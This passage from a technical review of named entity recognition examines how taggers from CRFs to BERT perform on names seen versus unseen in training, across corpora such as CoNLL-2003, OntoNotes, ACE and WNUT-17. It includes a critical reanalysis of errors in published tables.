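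The plus-or-minus figures in Tu and Lignos's tables are standard deviations over five training runs, which show how much the scores depend on randomness in training. They don't include sampling error, because every run was tested on the same mentions. On the seen, type-confusable mentions in OntoNotes, for example, BERT's recall was 85.61 with a standard deviation of 0.00, but that group has only about 820 mentions, so the sampling error is still 1.2 points. A study that reports only variation between runs can make a difference on a small group look much more reliable than it is.

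### Choosing a statistic

The seen-unseen gap is a difference, but one could also divide unseen recall by seen recall, or compare the shares of mentions that the tagger missed. These can disagree about which of two taggers generalises better. Applying the formula to Flair's overall recall of 93.66 and unseen recall of 89.93 on ReCoNLL gives:

| | BERT | Flair |
|---|---|---|
| Seen recall | 96.4 | 97.0 |
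| Unseen recall | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Gap in points | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Unseen recall / seen recall | 0.912 | 0.927 |
| Unseen error rate / seen error rate | 3.33 | 3.41 |

Flair looks better on the gap and the ratio of recalls, while BERT looks slightly better on the ratio of error rates. Flair has fewer errors in both groups, but its advantage is proportionally larger on seen mentions. (The difference between 3.33 and 3.41 is far too small to mean anything by itself, as each ratio depends on only about a hundred missed seen mentions.)

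The disagreement becomes much larger as taggers improve. Suppose a tagger's recall rises from 80% to 98% on seen names and from 60% to 94% on unseen ones. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, but the ratio of error rates rises from 2 to 3, so whether generalisation has improved depends on the measure. The gap is the one to use for estimating how many more names the tagger will miss in unfamiliar text. The error ratio shows how concentrated the remaining errors are among new names, which may be more useful for fixing them.

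A small gap can also mean that a tagger has low recall on both seen and unseen names. On the Usenet text in ACE, the gap that Augenstein and colleagues measured was close to zero because average recall was below 1% for both. No single statistic is safe to use alone, but if a paper gives both recalls and the unseen share, readers can calculate whichever one they need.

Averaging raises a similar problem. A micro-average pools all mentions, while a macro-average calculates a score for each entity type or corpus and weights the scores equally. Suppose a test set has 90 unseen people and 10 unseen organisations. One tagger finds 81 of the people and 4 of the organisations, and another finds 72 and 8. The first is ahead on pooled recall, 85% to 80%, but behind on the macro-average, 65% to 80%. If both find 95% of the seen mentions of each type, the first has the smaller gap on pooled recall (10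 points to 15) but the larger gap on the macro-average (30 points to 15).

Augenstein and colleagues used macro-averages over corpora, which can give very small groups a lot of influence. The 13 seen mentions in their UMBC Twitter test set count as much as the 10,029 in OntoNotes newswire. The three taggers recalled 23%, 54% and 69% of the 13 UMBC mentions, or three, seven and nine names.

Pooling has a less obvious drawback, because the seen and unseen groups contain different mixes of entity types. In ReCoNLL, people make up about half of the unseen mentions but only 8% of the seen ones, while locations make up 11% of the unseen mentions and 46% of the seen ones. A tagger that finds 98% of locations and 90% of people, whether or not the names are new, would have a pooled gap of 5.4 points on these two types. Calculating the gap separately for each type avoids this problem but makes the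 groups smaller. For example, ReCoNLL has only about 240 seen mentions of people.

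## How many test mentions are new

The unseen share, u in the formula for overall recall, varies a great deal between corpora. Augenstein and colleagues measured it on 19 English test sets and found values from 35.1% to 93.1%. Here are twelve of them, each with the number of mentions in its training set:

| Test set | Training mentions | Unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 development set | 20,061 | 35.1% |
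| OntoNotes broadcast news | 8,316 | 41.2% |
| ACE broadcast conversation | 1,157 | 41.8% |
| ACE newswire | 2,624 | 45.3% |
| OntoNotes newswire | 33,676 | 45.4% |
| CoNLL-2003 test set | 20,061 | 49.6% |
| ACE telephone conversations | 1,639 | 60.1% |
| MUC-7 newswire | 552 | 72.0% |
| Ritter tweets | 816 | 74.6% |
| OntoNotes telephone conversations | 856 | 84.7% |
| ACE weblogs | 954 | 85.3% |
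| UMBC tweets | 321 | 93.1% |

(The text of the paper names ACE newswire as the lowest, but its own table has the CoNLL-2003 development set there.)

Including the type in the definition makes little difference on the CoNLL-2003 test set. Tu and Lignos, who do compare types, found that 47.6% of the mentions in ReCoNLL, the corrected version, were unseen. Their figure includes miscellaneous names, only 35.5% of which are unseen. Without these names it would be 49.3%, almost the same as the 49.6% in the table.

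The baseline in the CoNLL-2003 competition supports these figures. A lookup tagger can only find seen mentions, so its recall can't be higher than the seen share. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder reported a baseline recall of 50.9% for English, just under the 52.4% of mentions that Tu and Lignos count as seen. For German the recall was only 28.9% and the F1 30.3, which suggests that far more of the German mentions were new. The German training set has about half as many mentions as the English one. (The lookup tagger that Augenstein and colleagues built had a recall of only 23.0% on the English test set, which is hard to explain when about half of the mentions had occurred in training.)

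Tu and Lignos found 39.6% of mentions unseen in Spanish, 54.6% in Dutch and 30.3% in OntoNotes English. The OntoNotes figure is lower than any in the table, even though the table covers much of the same text. Augenstein and colleagues treated each genre as a separate corpus, and 47.5% of the mentions in their six OntoNotes test sets combined were unseen. Tu and Lignos put all the genres in one training set, so a name from a newspaper article counts as seen when it comes up in a telephone call. They also set aside less of the corpus for testing, which left more for training. Leaving out dates and numbers raises the 30.3% only to about 33%.

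### Differences between entity types

People are much more likely to be new than places, which stay in the news for longer. These are Tu and Lignos's unseen shares for the three CoNLL corpora:

| Corpus | Location | Organisation | Person | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (ReCoNLL) | 17.9% | 45.9% | 85.3% | 35.5% |
| Spanish | 24.4% | 30.8% | 68.9% | 60.9% |
| Dutch | 36.8% | 52.2% | 72.6% | 51.2% |

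The unseen share varies even more across the more detailed types in OntoNotes. Only 10.5% of countries, cities and other places with a government are unseen, against 48.9% of people, 80.0% of facilities such as airports and bridges, and 83.1% of works of art. An overall unseen share therefore depends partly on which types the annotators marked.

Many of the people not mentioned in the training data have a first name or surname that does appear there. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* gives the shares of exact matches, partial matches and new mentions for several pairs of training and test sets. It maps the OntoNotes and WNUT-17 entity types to those of CoNLL-2003.

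| Training set | Test set | Location | Organisation | Person | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | CoNLL-2003 | 82 / 4 / 14 | 54 / 17 / 29 | 14 / 43 / 43 | 52 / 20 / 28 |
| OntoNotes | OntoNotes | 87 / 6 / 7 | 54 / 32 / 14 | 49 / 36 / 15 | 69 / 20 / 11 |
| CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | 70 / 7 / 23 | 18 / 45 / 38 | 16 / 46 / 38 | 42 / 28 / 30 |
| WNUT-17 | WNUT-17 | 0 / 11 / 89 | 0 / 5 / 95 | 0 / 13 / 87 | 0 / 12 / 88 |
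| CoNLL-2003 | WNUT-17 | 26 / 9 / 65 | 8 / 15 / 77 | 1 / 16 / 83 | 7 / 14 / 78 |

Half of the unseen people in the CoNLL-2003 test set share a word with a person in the training set. When the training data for the OntoNotes test set comes from CoNLL-2003 instead of OntoNotes, the share of test mentions without an exact match in training rises from 31% to 58%. Most places still have one, but the share of mentions with an exact match falls from 54% to 18% for organisations and from 49% to 16% for people.

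### Corpus size and repeated stories

Training set size explains only part of the variation in unseen share. Larger training sets include more names, and the smallest ones in the first table have some of the highest unseen shares. But ACE broadcast conversation has an unseen share of 41.8% and ACE weblogs 85.3%, although their training sets are similar in size. The broadcasts repeat names more, with 658 distinct names in 1,746 mentions, compared with 931 in 1,716 for the weblogs.

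Repetition lowers the unseen share only if the same names occur in both the training and the test set. The ACE telephone conversations have 329 distinct names in 2,667 mentions because, according to Augenstein and colleagues, they are all about the same story. Even so, 60.1% of the test mentions are unseen. This could happen if speakers repeated a few names many times in the test conversations but never used them in the training ones.

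In 1997, Palmer and Day, in *A Statistical Profile of the Named Entity Task*, compared news text in six languages. They randomly set aside about 450 names from each corpus as a test set and counted how many also occurred in the rest of it, which they called the vocabulary transfer rate. Subtracting their rates from 100% gives the unseen shares:

| Language | Source | Names in corpus | All unseen | Locations unseen | People unseen |
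|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Xinhua | 3,605 | 26.8% | 12.9% | 57.4% |
| Portuguese | Radiobras | 2,698 | 38.7% | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | Kyodo | 1,493 | 40.8% | 27.3% | 62.5% |
| Spanish | Agence France Presse | 2,593 | 51.9% | 28.6% | 86.3% |
| French | Le Monde | 1,820 | 76.4% | 54.1% | 88.8% |
| English | Wall Street Journal | 1,789 | 78.8% | 57.3% | 86.7% |

These shares depend partly on the articles in each corpus, so they don't rank the languages themselves. The Chinese articles were very alike, and three common words for China made up a fifth of all location mentions. The French articles came from a single issue of Le Monde and ranged from world politics to Paris fashion. Corpus size doesn't explain the order, since the Japanese corpus is the smallest and has only the third-lowest unseen share.

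Palmer and Day also looked at how the share of familiar names grows with the training set. A few very common names account for many mentions, so the first few hundred training names cover a lot of the test set. Growth then slows, because most of the remaining names are rare and may never appear in any training set. In all six languages, most of the gain came from the first 450 or so distinct training names. Annotating more text of the same kind therefore reduces the unseen share only slowly.

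They used these rates to estimate the recall that any system should be able to reach. Their formula assumes that a few simple patterns find 95% of dates and numbers, and that a lookup finds every familiar name. In Portuguese, dates and numbers make up 29.8% of the mentions and names the other 70.3% (the figures are rounded), which gives

0.95 × 29.8% + 0.613 × 70.3% = 71.4%

Published estimates suggest that a word list taken from the training data would find 71.3% of the test mentions in the Portuguese corpus and 38.4% in the English one. A system with 75% recall would therefore have learned very little beyond its word list on the Portuguese corpus, but a lot on the English one.

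### Names that change over time

The two CoNLL-2003 evaluation sets share a training set, so comparing them gives a fairly direct measure of the effect of time. The share of unseen mentions is 35.1% in the development set, which dates from the same period as the training set, and 49.6% in the test set, which dates from about three months later. The mix of entity types doesn't explain the increase, because names of people, the type most often unseen, make up 39% of mentions in the development set and 33% in the test set.

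Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2020), in *Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition*, followed the change over a longer period. They annotated 2,000 English tweets from each year from 2014 to 2019, then counted how many of the distinct names in each earlier year also occurred in 2019. The overlap grew as the years got closer to 2019. Between 2014 and 2018 it rose by about eight percentage points for organisations and three to four for people and locations. People had the lowest overlap. The rise was not perfectly steady, as locations from 2017 overlapped less with 2019 than those from 2016 did. (Recall on unseen names was also higher after training on recent tweets, so the names are probably not the only thing that changed.)

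A random split hides this effect, because it puts tweets from every year in both the training and test sets. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro therefore recommend testing on the most recent data, which is closer to how people use a tagger.

Later datasets cover shorter periods. For *Named Entity Recognition in Twitter*, Ushio, Barbieri and colleagues annotated 11,382 tweets from September 2019 to August 2021 to study short-term change. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) found that all the language models it tested scored lower on NER for later tweets, and that further pretraining on text from the test period did not help.

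Names may also change faster in some kinds of text than in others. Augenstein and colleagues took the names in one corpus and counted how many mentions in other corpora of the same kind they covered:

| Source of the names | Mentions in source | Coverage of other corpora |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes newswire | 52,055 | 35.4–57.3% |
| CoNLL-2003 training set | 20,061 | 20.1–48.7% |
| ACE newswire | 3,835 | 10.4–18.6% |
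| MSM 2013 training tweets | 2,815 | 10.4–16.2% |
| Ritter tweets | 1,221 | 9.3–14.3% |
| UMBC tweets | 510 | 3.0–6.1% |

They concluded that names change less in newswire than on Twitter. Much of the difference could come from size, though, because the Twitter corpora are far smaller. ACE newswire and the MSM tweets are close in size, and their coverage is nearly the same. The news corpora span a longer period, so similar coverage would still be consistent with names changing more slowly in news. But the evidence for this is weaker than the two large newswire corpora make it look.

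### Test sets built from new names

Some researchers remove the overlap on purpose. For WNUT-17, Derczynski and colleagues used 1,000 older tweets as the training set and collected new text from 2017. The development set consists of YouTube comments, and the test set comes from Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange. They discarded texts that contained names from the training set and chose tweets from the time of events such as the Rigopiano avalanche, when little-known places appear in the news. The test set has 1,040 mentions according to the proceedings version of their paper, and 1,070 according to the copy on the workshop's website.

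The names are new only relative to those 1,000 tweets. As the overlap table above shows, 26% of the WNUT-17 locations occur as locations in the CoNLL-2003 training set, which is Reuters news from 1996. Anyone who trains on other data needs to recount the overlap.

Filtering by surface form can also leave different names for the same person in the training and test sets, such as "Anna Berg" in one and "Berg" in the other. Splitting by entity is stricter because it keeps all of a person's names on the same side. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) does this for 84 historical figures from the Mongol world, with 17 in the development set and 67 in the test set. It also keeps different people who share a name on the same side. Its task is to decide whether two names refer to the same person, not to find names in text, but the method would work for NER if annotators recorded who each mention refers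 to. The five corpora described earlier are mostly used for NER without this information.

Other recent corpora keep some overlap, and their papers report it. The test set of *Padārtha*, the Sanskrit benchmark, has 5,000 verses chosen because they contain rare names (those found in at most five verses). Of the distinct surface forms, 73.14% are unseen, but they make up only 50.47% of the mentions because seen names recur more often.

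*What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (Leaman, Islamaj and Lu, 2026) compares nine biomedical corpora using a different statistic, Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct names that occur in both the training and test sets divided by the number that occur in either. It was 6.6% for JNLPBA and 9.1% for CellLink, a corpus of cell names. These figures don't mean that over 90% of test mentions are unseen. If a training set has 1,000 distinct names, a test set has 200, and 100 are in both, the Jaccard overlap is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, even though half of the distinct test names are in the training set. In CellLink, the overlap for single words inside names was higher, at 27.9%, because biologists build new names such as "resting NK cells" from familiar words.

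Removing familiar names makes a test harder, but also less like ordinary text. Discarding every text that contains a known name also removes any new names in it. For example, a sentence that introduces an unknown village as being near a well-known city would be lost, although such sentences are common and probably easier to label. WNUT-17 is further biased because it includes a Reddit sentence only if two automatic taggers both found a proper noun in it, which may have excluded some of the oddly spelled names that are hardest to recognise. Its training, development and test sets also come from different sources, so a low score can't be attributed to new names alone.

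Taillé and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, have unrealistically high overlap between training and test mentions, because a tagger in use processes far more text than its training set contains. The right share of new names depends on the use. A company that tags the same kind of financial news every day will meet many familiar names, while a team responding to a disaster in a new region will meet few. Testing on text collected after the training set, from the source where the tagger will be used, preserves the mix of old and new names found there.

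## The gap in taggers with hand-built features and early word embeddings

Taggers had long done worse on tweets and web pages than on newswire. Researchers usually explained this by noting that most taggers were trained on newswire and that social media text is noisy. Augenstein and colleagues pointed out that nobody had checked whether the cause was a larger share of unseen names or unfamiliar wording around them. Their 2017 study therefore compared three taggers on seen and unseen names in seven English corpora. It is still the broadest measurement for taggers of that generation, although its published tables contain some errors.

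### Three taggers on nineteen test sets

The taggers differ mainly in how much they know about a word beyond the labelled training text.

CRFSuite is a plain CRF with no outside information, and nobody had tuned it for a particular kind of text.

Stanford NER is also a CRF, but its developers tuned its features on CoNLL-2003. One of these features is word shape, which replaces each letter with a mark for upper or lower case. The tagger simplifies the shapes of long words so that more names have the same shape, which lets it apply what it learned from one name to another.

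SENNA is an early neural network that replaces most hand-built features with word embeddings and gazetteers (lists of known names). Its embeddings took seven weeks to train on unlabelled text from Wikipedia, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal.

Augenstein and colleagues trained each tagger separately on each corpus, or on each genre within ACE and OntoNotes, and tested it on held-out text of the same kind. The 19 resulting test sets all use the entity types person, location and organisation. The split into seen and unseen names does not depend on entity type.

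### Recall on seen and unseen names

All three taggers found far fewer of the unseen names. These are averages over the 19 test sets, each with equal weight:

| Tagger | Seen recall | Unseen recall | Gap in points | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFSuite | 67.17 | 37.27 | 29.9 | 54.84 |
| Stanford NER | 78.43 | 40.12 | 38.3 | 59.26 |
| SENNA | 74.38 | 51.91 | 22.5 | 60.55 |

Like the toy taggers A and B, Stanford NER and SENNA have similar overall scores but different abilities. Their overall F1 differed by only 1.3 points, but SENNA's recall was 12 points higher on unseen names and Stanford NER's was 4 points higher on seen names. SENNA did better on names of people, the type most often unseen, with an average F1 of 65.05 against 59.74 for Stanford NER. It did slightly worse on locations and organisations.

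Precision fell less than recall. Averaged over the three taggers, precision dropped from 91.25 on seen names to 73.53 on unseen ones, while recall dropped from 73.32 to 43.10. So when the taggers missed a new name, they usually left it unmarked rather than mislabelling it.

Augenstein and colleagues credit SENNA's better recall on new names to its embeddings, which can give an unfamiliar name a representation similar to that of familiar ones. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings, because SENNA also had gazetteers, which can contain names absent from the training data. In the CoNLL-2003 competition, five teams that added gazetteers and no other outside data reported 1% to 22% fewer errors on the English development set, according to Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder.

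The averages also hide very large differences between corpora. Here are seen and unseen recall for some of the test sets:

| Test set | Training mentions | CRFSuite | Stanford NER | SENNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 test set | 20,061 | 89.98 / 76.76 | 94.07 / 79.05 | 91.77 / 87.32 |
| OntoNotes newswire | 33,676 | 90.44 / 63.00 | 93.98 / 65.80 | not usable |
| MUC-7 test set | 552 | 74.79 / 41.22 | 92.53 / 37.20 | 87.60 / 50.24 |
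| ACE newswire | 2,624 | 64.80 / 22.40 | 69.79 / 25.32 | 63.14 / 36.43 |
| ACE telephone conversations | 1,639 | 45.37 / 23.66 | 63.17 / 24.11 | 64.39 / 69.90 |
| ACE weblogs | 954 | 60.71 / 15.38 | 77.68 / 12.77 | 38.39 / 20.77 |
| Ritter tweets | 816 | 65.05 / 19.54 | 79.61 / 19.54 | 68.93 / 36.75 |

On the CoNLL-2003 test set, Stanford NER found 2,348 of the 2,496 seen mentions and 1,939 of the 2,453 unseen ones, a recall gap of 15 points. On the ACE weblogs, it found 87 of the 112 seen mentions and 83 of the 650 unseen ones, a gap of 65 points. Recall was 16 points lower on the weblogs than on CoNLL for seen mentions and 66 points lower for unseen ones. Nearly all the extra difficulty of the weblogs was therefore in the unseen names, which made up 85% of the mentions there.

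A single figure for a tagger's gap therefore means little unless the corpus is given, and it also depends on how the results are averaged. When the mentions from all 19 test sets are pooled, Stanford NER's recall is about 92% on seen names and 58% on unseen ones. Both figures are much higher than the averages that weight each test set equally, because OntoNotes newswire alone supplies more than a third of the mentions.

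SENNA's small gap on CoNLL-2003, 4.5 points, may be partly a matter of what it had read. The CoNLL-2003 articles come from the same Reuters collection as some of the text behind its embeddings, so SENNA had probably processed many of the "unseen" names before, without labels. (On the ACE telephone conversations, SENNA even did better on unseen names. About 85% of the names in that corpus are of people, which suits SENNA, though this doesn't explain why the seen names were harder.)

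Training size explains some of the variation between corpora. In another experiment, the team cut every training set to the number of names in the smallest one, the UMBC tweets. Stanford NER's F1 on the CoNLL-2003 test set fell from 87.10 to 54.58. On the ACE weblogs it barely changed, from 32.34 to 32.73, so the two thirds of the weblog training names that were removed had apparently not helped. At equal size, the three taggers averaged an F1 of 52.5 on newswire, 40.5 on Twitter and 37.5 on weblogs. That is a substantial gap of 12 to 15 points, although the journal version's conclusion describes the web and social media scores as similar to those for newswire. The MUC-7 results also suggest that size is not the only factor, since that corpus has fewer training names than the weblogs, yet Stanford NER found nearly three times the share of unseen names in it.

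These systems are old, and in 2020 *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* criticised the study for covering only models designed before 2011 that nobody used any more. The pattern for CRFs has held up since, however. In 2026, *Padārtha* reported that a CRF with word, affix and neighbouring-word features recalled 71.9% of seen names and 8.8% of unseen ones in Sanskrit verse, using five broad entity types. Gemini 3 Flash, a large language model given five worked examples with each passage, recalled 86.3% and 67.2%. The Sanskrit test set favours rare names, so these gaps are probably wider than they would be in a random sample.

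### Errors in the published figures

Anyone reusing the study's table of seen and unseen scores should leave out SENNA's "unseen" rows for all six OntoNotes sections and the MSM 2013 tweets. These rows repeat Stanford NER's "seen" rows digit for digit, which is clearly a copying error and makes SENNA look almost perfect on new names.

SENNA's "seen" rows for the same seven test sets are also doubtful, and appear to be its real unseen scores. Averaging them with the unseen rows for the other 12 test sets, after swapping SENNA's two Usenet rows, gives exactly the printed unseen averages for precision, recall and F1. So the averages at the foot of the table are probably right, even though some of the rows above them are wrong.

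A second check is to leave out the faulty rows. On the other 12 test sets, SENNA's F1 averages about 74.0 on seen names and 52.6 on unseen ones. That gap of 21.4 points is close to the 21.77 that Augenstein and colleagues report for all 19 test sets.

The faulty rows also affect the columns that average the three taggers, and the overall F1 scores in the text, 76.74 and 53.76, come from those columns. The averages at the foot of the table are 79.55 and 50.72, a gap of nearly 29 points. The paper's conclusion gives the difference as "about 17 points", which matches neither pair.

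The study lists 4,229 mentions of people, places and organisations in the CoNLL-2003 development set, but Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder count 5,020. About 16% of the mentions seem to be missing, which could affect every result for that set, including its low share of unseen mentions. The test set has no such shortfall.

### Features shared with training names

A CRF never handles a name as a single unit. It breaks the name and its surroundings into features, and a name that is new as a whole can still have many familiar ones. The study's example is "Xoxarle". Suppose the training names include "Kenneth" and "Simone" but none beginning with X:

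| Feature of "Xoxarle" | Training name with the same feature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| shape: Xxxxxxx | Kenneth | seen |
| last letter: e | Simone | seen |
| first letter: X | none | unseen |

The tagger has learned weights for the first two features and can use them as evidence that "Xoxarle" is a person, but it has learned nothing about names that begin with X. So we might expect a tagger to do well on new names if most of their features are familiar, and badly if they aren't.

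Augenstein and colleagues tested this with Stanford NER. For each corpus they calculated the percentage of unseen features separately for seen and unseen names, and plotted it against F1. Across all the points, a lower percentage of unseen features went with a higher F1. (The journal version has this the wrong way round in one sentence, but the preprint has it right.)

But this correlation comes mostly from the difference between seen and unseen names. Unseen names have more unseen features and lower scores, so the points form two clusters, and a line through both slopes downwards. There was no clear trend within either cluster. Corpora whose unseen names had more familiar features did not tend to score higher on those names, as they should have if unfamiliar features were the main obstacle. Perhaps a few features matter much more than the rest, so that a simple count predicts scores poorly.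 Stanford NER often beat CRFSuite even though a smaller proportion of its features were familiar.

Two corpora fell outside the clusters. In the ACE Usenet text, where the training labels were misleading, seen names scored very low despite having familiar features. In the UMBC tweets, seen names scored high despite having many unfamiliar features, because the names were unambiguous. In both corpora, a name's training label mattered more than how many of its features were familiar.

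### What the lookup scores predict

The team also ran a lookup tagger on every test set. Its F1 averaged 26.24, less than half that of any trained tagger, but they found that its scores predicted which corpora the trained taggers would do well on. They concluded that something like memorisation accounts for a large part of the trained taggers' performance.

They give no correlation between lookup F1 and Stanford NER's F1, but one can calculate it from their tables. Across the 19 test sets, it is 0.58, a moderate relationship with large exceptions. On the MSM tweets, the lookup tagger scored 11.35 and Stanford NER 70.34. On ACE newswire, the lookup tagger did much better, at 38.18, and Stanford NER much worse, at 51.48. The share of tokens that belong to names predicts Stanford NER's F1 about as well as lookup F1 does, with a correlation of 0.57. The unseen share predicts it better than either,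 with a correlation of −0.75.

None of these correlations shows that the taggers memorise. A lookup score is high when many test names also occur in the training data, and any tagger that does better on familiar names, for whatever reason, will score higher on the same corpora. Larger training sets also help both kinds of tagger, giving a lookup tagger more strings and a CRF more examples of how names are spelled and used. The correlations could equally arise because both scores depend on overlap and training size.

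Memorisation can't fully explain Stanford NER's correct answers. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, 45% of the mentions that Stanford NER got right were unseen, and a lookup tagger can't find any of those. On the ACE weblogs, 49% of Stanford NER's correct answers were unseen mentions, although it missed most of the unseen mentions there.

The lookup scores also have a problem. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, where 50.4% of the mentions are seen, the lookup tagger found only 23.01%, so it missed more than half of the names it should have stored.

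Ambiguous names could account for only some of these misses. In ReCoNLL, Tu and Lignos found that 1.5% of the mentions had a surface form that was labelled only with other types in training. A further 4.6% were seen mentions whose surface form had more than one type in the test set. If the lookup tagger had missed all of these, it would have lost about 6 points, but the shortfall is 27. The tagger could also store O as the label of a string that was usually not a name, such as "Google" when it meant the search engine. That wouldn't explain its F1 of only 40.52 on locations, since few place names are also ordinary words and more than four fifths of the test locations occurred in training.

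Other lookup taggers did much better on the same test set:

| Lookup tagger | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenstein and colleagues, three types | 54.36 | 23.01 | 32.33 |
| CoNLL-2003 baseline, four types | 71.91 | 50.90 | 59.61 |
| *Interpretability Analysis* | 84.1 | 56.6 | 67.7 |

The last row comes from *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (2020). The tagger's recall is higher than the share of seen mentions, which would be impossible if it stored only whole names. It probably looks up single words, so it can recognise a new name made of familiar words.

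The 23.01 is most likely due to how the team built its lookup tagger, although the paper doesn't describe the program in enough detail to find the cause. The shortfall isn't limited to CoNLL-2003. Across the 19 test sets, an average of 38.5% of mentions were seen, but the lookup tagger's recall averaged 21.99%. Its scores are therefore a poor estimate of how well a tagger can perform using only memorised strings. This may also be why the share of unseen mentions, which can be calculated without a tagger, was the better predictor.

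### Training on newswire and testing elsewhere

In the last experiment, the team trained the taggers on OntoNotes newswire, the largest corpus, and tested them on the other 18 test sets. "Seen" now means that a name occurred in OntoNotes newswire. Average scores fell a long way, from an F1 of 59.26 to 41.45 for Stanford NER and from 60.55 to 40.51 for SENNA. The gap between seen and unseen names shrank as well:

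| Average of the three taggers | Seen F1 | Unseen F1 | Seen recall | Unseen recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same corpus | 79.55 | 50.72 | 73.32 | 43.10 |
| Trained on OntoNotes newswire | 56.10 | 47.73 | 46.79 | 43.11 |

The recall gap fell from 30 points to less than 4 only because recall on seen names dropped. The taggers now missed more than half of the seen names, while recall on unseen names stayed the same. The comparison isn't exact, because each group contains different names and the first row covers one more test set, but it still clearly shows that the gap can narrow without any improvement on unseen names.

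One reason for the fall is that corpora differ in what is labelled as a name and which type it is given. OntoNotes has separate types for products, events, works of art, and national, religious and political groups, and the team relabelled all of these as O. Some of the same strings can be labelled as names in another corpus. A tagger that has learned from OntoNotes that a string is not a person, place or organisation will be wrong about a name that counts as familiar.

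On both CoNLL-2003 sets the order was reversed, and unseen names scored higher than seen ones. Average F1 was 59.52 for unseen names and 54.85 for seen names on the test set, and 67.26 and 56.85 on the development set. Unseen names also scored higher on three of the Twitter test sets, though by less than a point on two of them.

Augenstein and colleagues suggest two causes for the CoNLL result. The first, that testing on a different corpus encourages better generalisation, restates the result more than it explains it. The second is that CoNLL-2003 contains many cricket reports, in which players' names appear repeatedly in similar wording. A tagger could recognise an unknown cricketer from the wording alone. This would help most if the tagger had trained on similar reports, but this one had trained on OntoNotes. The cricket reports also don't explain why the seen names were so hard. Conflicting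 labels could explain that, for instance if the same name refers to a city in OntoNotes and a sports team in CoNLL.

The reversal may also be another error in the tables. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, Stanford NER's recall was 43.08 on seen names, 53.04 on unseen names and 44.11 overall. For the overall figure to be a weighted average of the other two, about 90% of the mentions would have to be seen, but by the study's own count, the names in OntoNotes newswire cover only 35.4% of CoNLL mentions. This arithmetic is approximate because the group scores leave out some kinds of error. Still, the recall figures would fit that coverage much better if the "seen" and "unseen" labels were swapped, in which case there would be no reversal on CoNLL.

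Training on newswire improved results for some small corpora. Stanford NER's F1 rose from 23.93 to 37.55 on the UMBC tweets and from 32.34 to 41.37 on the ACE weblogs. The paper recommends first running a lookup tagger, which takes far less time than training a full system, to find out whether a borrowed training set is likely to help. It reports that the trained taggers consistently do better with the borrowed data when the lookup tagger does.

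Their tables only partly support this for Stanford NER. The lookup tagger did worse when trained on OntoNotes newswire on nine of the 18 test sets, and Stanford NER did worse on all nine. The lookup tagger did better on the other nine, but Stanford NER improved on only six of them. The largest exception was OntoNotes broadcast news, where lookup F1 rose from 23.55 to 30.57 while Stanford NER's fell from 85.80 to 47.94. A drop in the lookup score was therefore a reliable sign that Stanford NER would also do worse, but a rise was a much weaker sign that it would do better.

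## The gap in recurrent networks and BERT

SENNA's gazetteers made it impossible to tell how much its word embeddings had helped. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* avoids this problem by keeping the tagger the same and changing only the word representations that go into it.

### Six word representations in one tagger

The tagger was a BiLSTM-CRF, a recurrent network followed by a CRF that chooses the tags. Taillé and colleagues tested it with six kinds of input:

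- GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence.
- GloVe + char adds a vector computed from the word's letters by a small network, which learns only from the NER training set.
- ELMo[0] is the first layer of the language model ELMo. It also works from letters, but it learned to do so on a large unlabelled corpus.
- ELMo adds two recurrent layers, so a word's vector also depends on the words around it.
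- Flair also uses context, but its language model works letter by letter.
- BERT was the large version. The team took the output of its last four layers as fixed input and did not fine-tune it.

The table gives F1 averaged over five runs for exact matches, partial matches and new mentions. In the last two columns, the tagger was trained on CoNLL-2003 and tested on another corpus.

| Input | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | CoNLL-2003 to OntoNotes | CoNLL-2003 to WNUT-17 |
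|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.1 / 85.3 / 81.1 | 96.2 / 82.9 / 63.8 | 93.7 / 73.0 / 57.4 | 53.9 / 46.3 / 13.3 |
| GloVe + char | 95.3 / 85.5 / 83.1 | 96.3 / 83.3 / 69.9 | 93.9 / 73.9 / 60.4 | 55.9 / 46.8 / 19.6 |
| ELMo[0] | 95.8 / 87.2 / 83.5 | 96.9 / 85.9 / 75.5 | 93.6 / 76.8 / 66.1 | 52.3 / 50.8 / 32.6 |
| ELMo | 95.9 / 89.2 / 85.8 | 97.1 / 88.0 / 79.9 | 94.3 / 79.2 / 72.4 | 55.8 / 52.7 / 36.5 |
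| Flair | 95.4 / 88.1 / 83.5 | 96.7 / 85.8 / 75.0 | 94.0 / 76.1 / 62.1 | 56.2 / 49.4 / 29.1 |
| BERT | 95.7 / 88.8 / 82.2 | 96.9 / 88.6 / 81.1 | 95.1 / 82.9 / 73.5 | 57.4 / 56.3 / 32.4 |

The choice of word representation hardly affects exact matches within a corpus. On OntoNotes, replacing GloVe with BERT adds 0.7 points on exact matches and 17.3 on new mentions. Overall F1 rises by only 3.1 points, from 90.4 to 93.5, because new mentions make up 11% of that test set. The smallest gap between exact matches and new mentions, for ELMo on CoNLL-2003, is still 10 points.

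Much of ELMo's advantage comes from spelling. On new mentions in OntoNotes, F1 rises from 69.9 with GloVe + char to 75.5 with ELMo[0], which represents each word without its context, and to 79.9 with full ELMo. ELMo[0] therefore accounts for more than half of the gain. When the tagger was trained on WNUT-17 itself, the three scores were 33.4, 45.4 and 49.5, and ELMo[0] accounted for three quarters of the gain. About 20% of the words in WNUT-17 test mentions have no GloVe vector, against 5% in CoNLL-2003 and 3% in OntoNotes. For those words the tagger can use only the letters and the context, and ELMo has learned about spelling from far more text than an NER training set contains.

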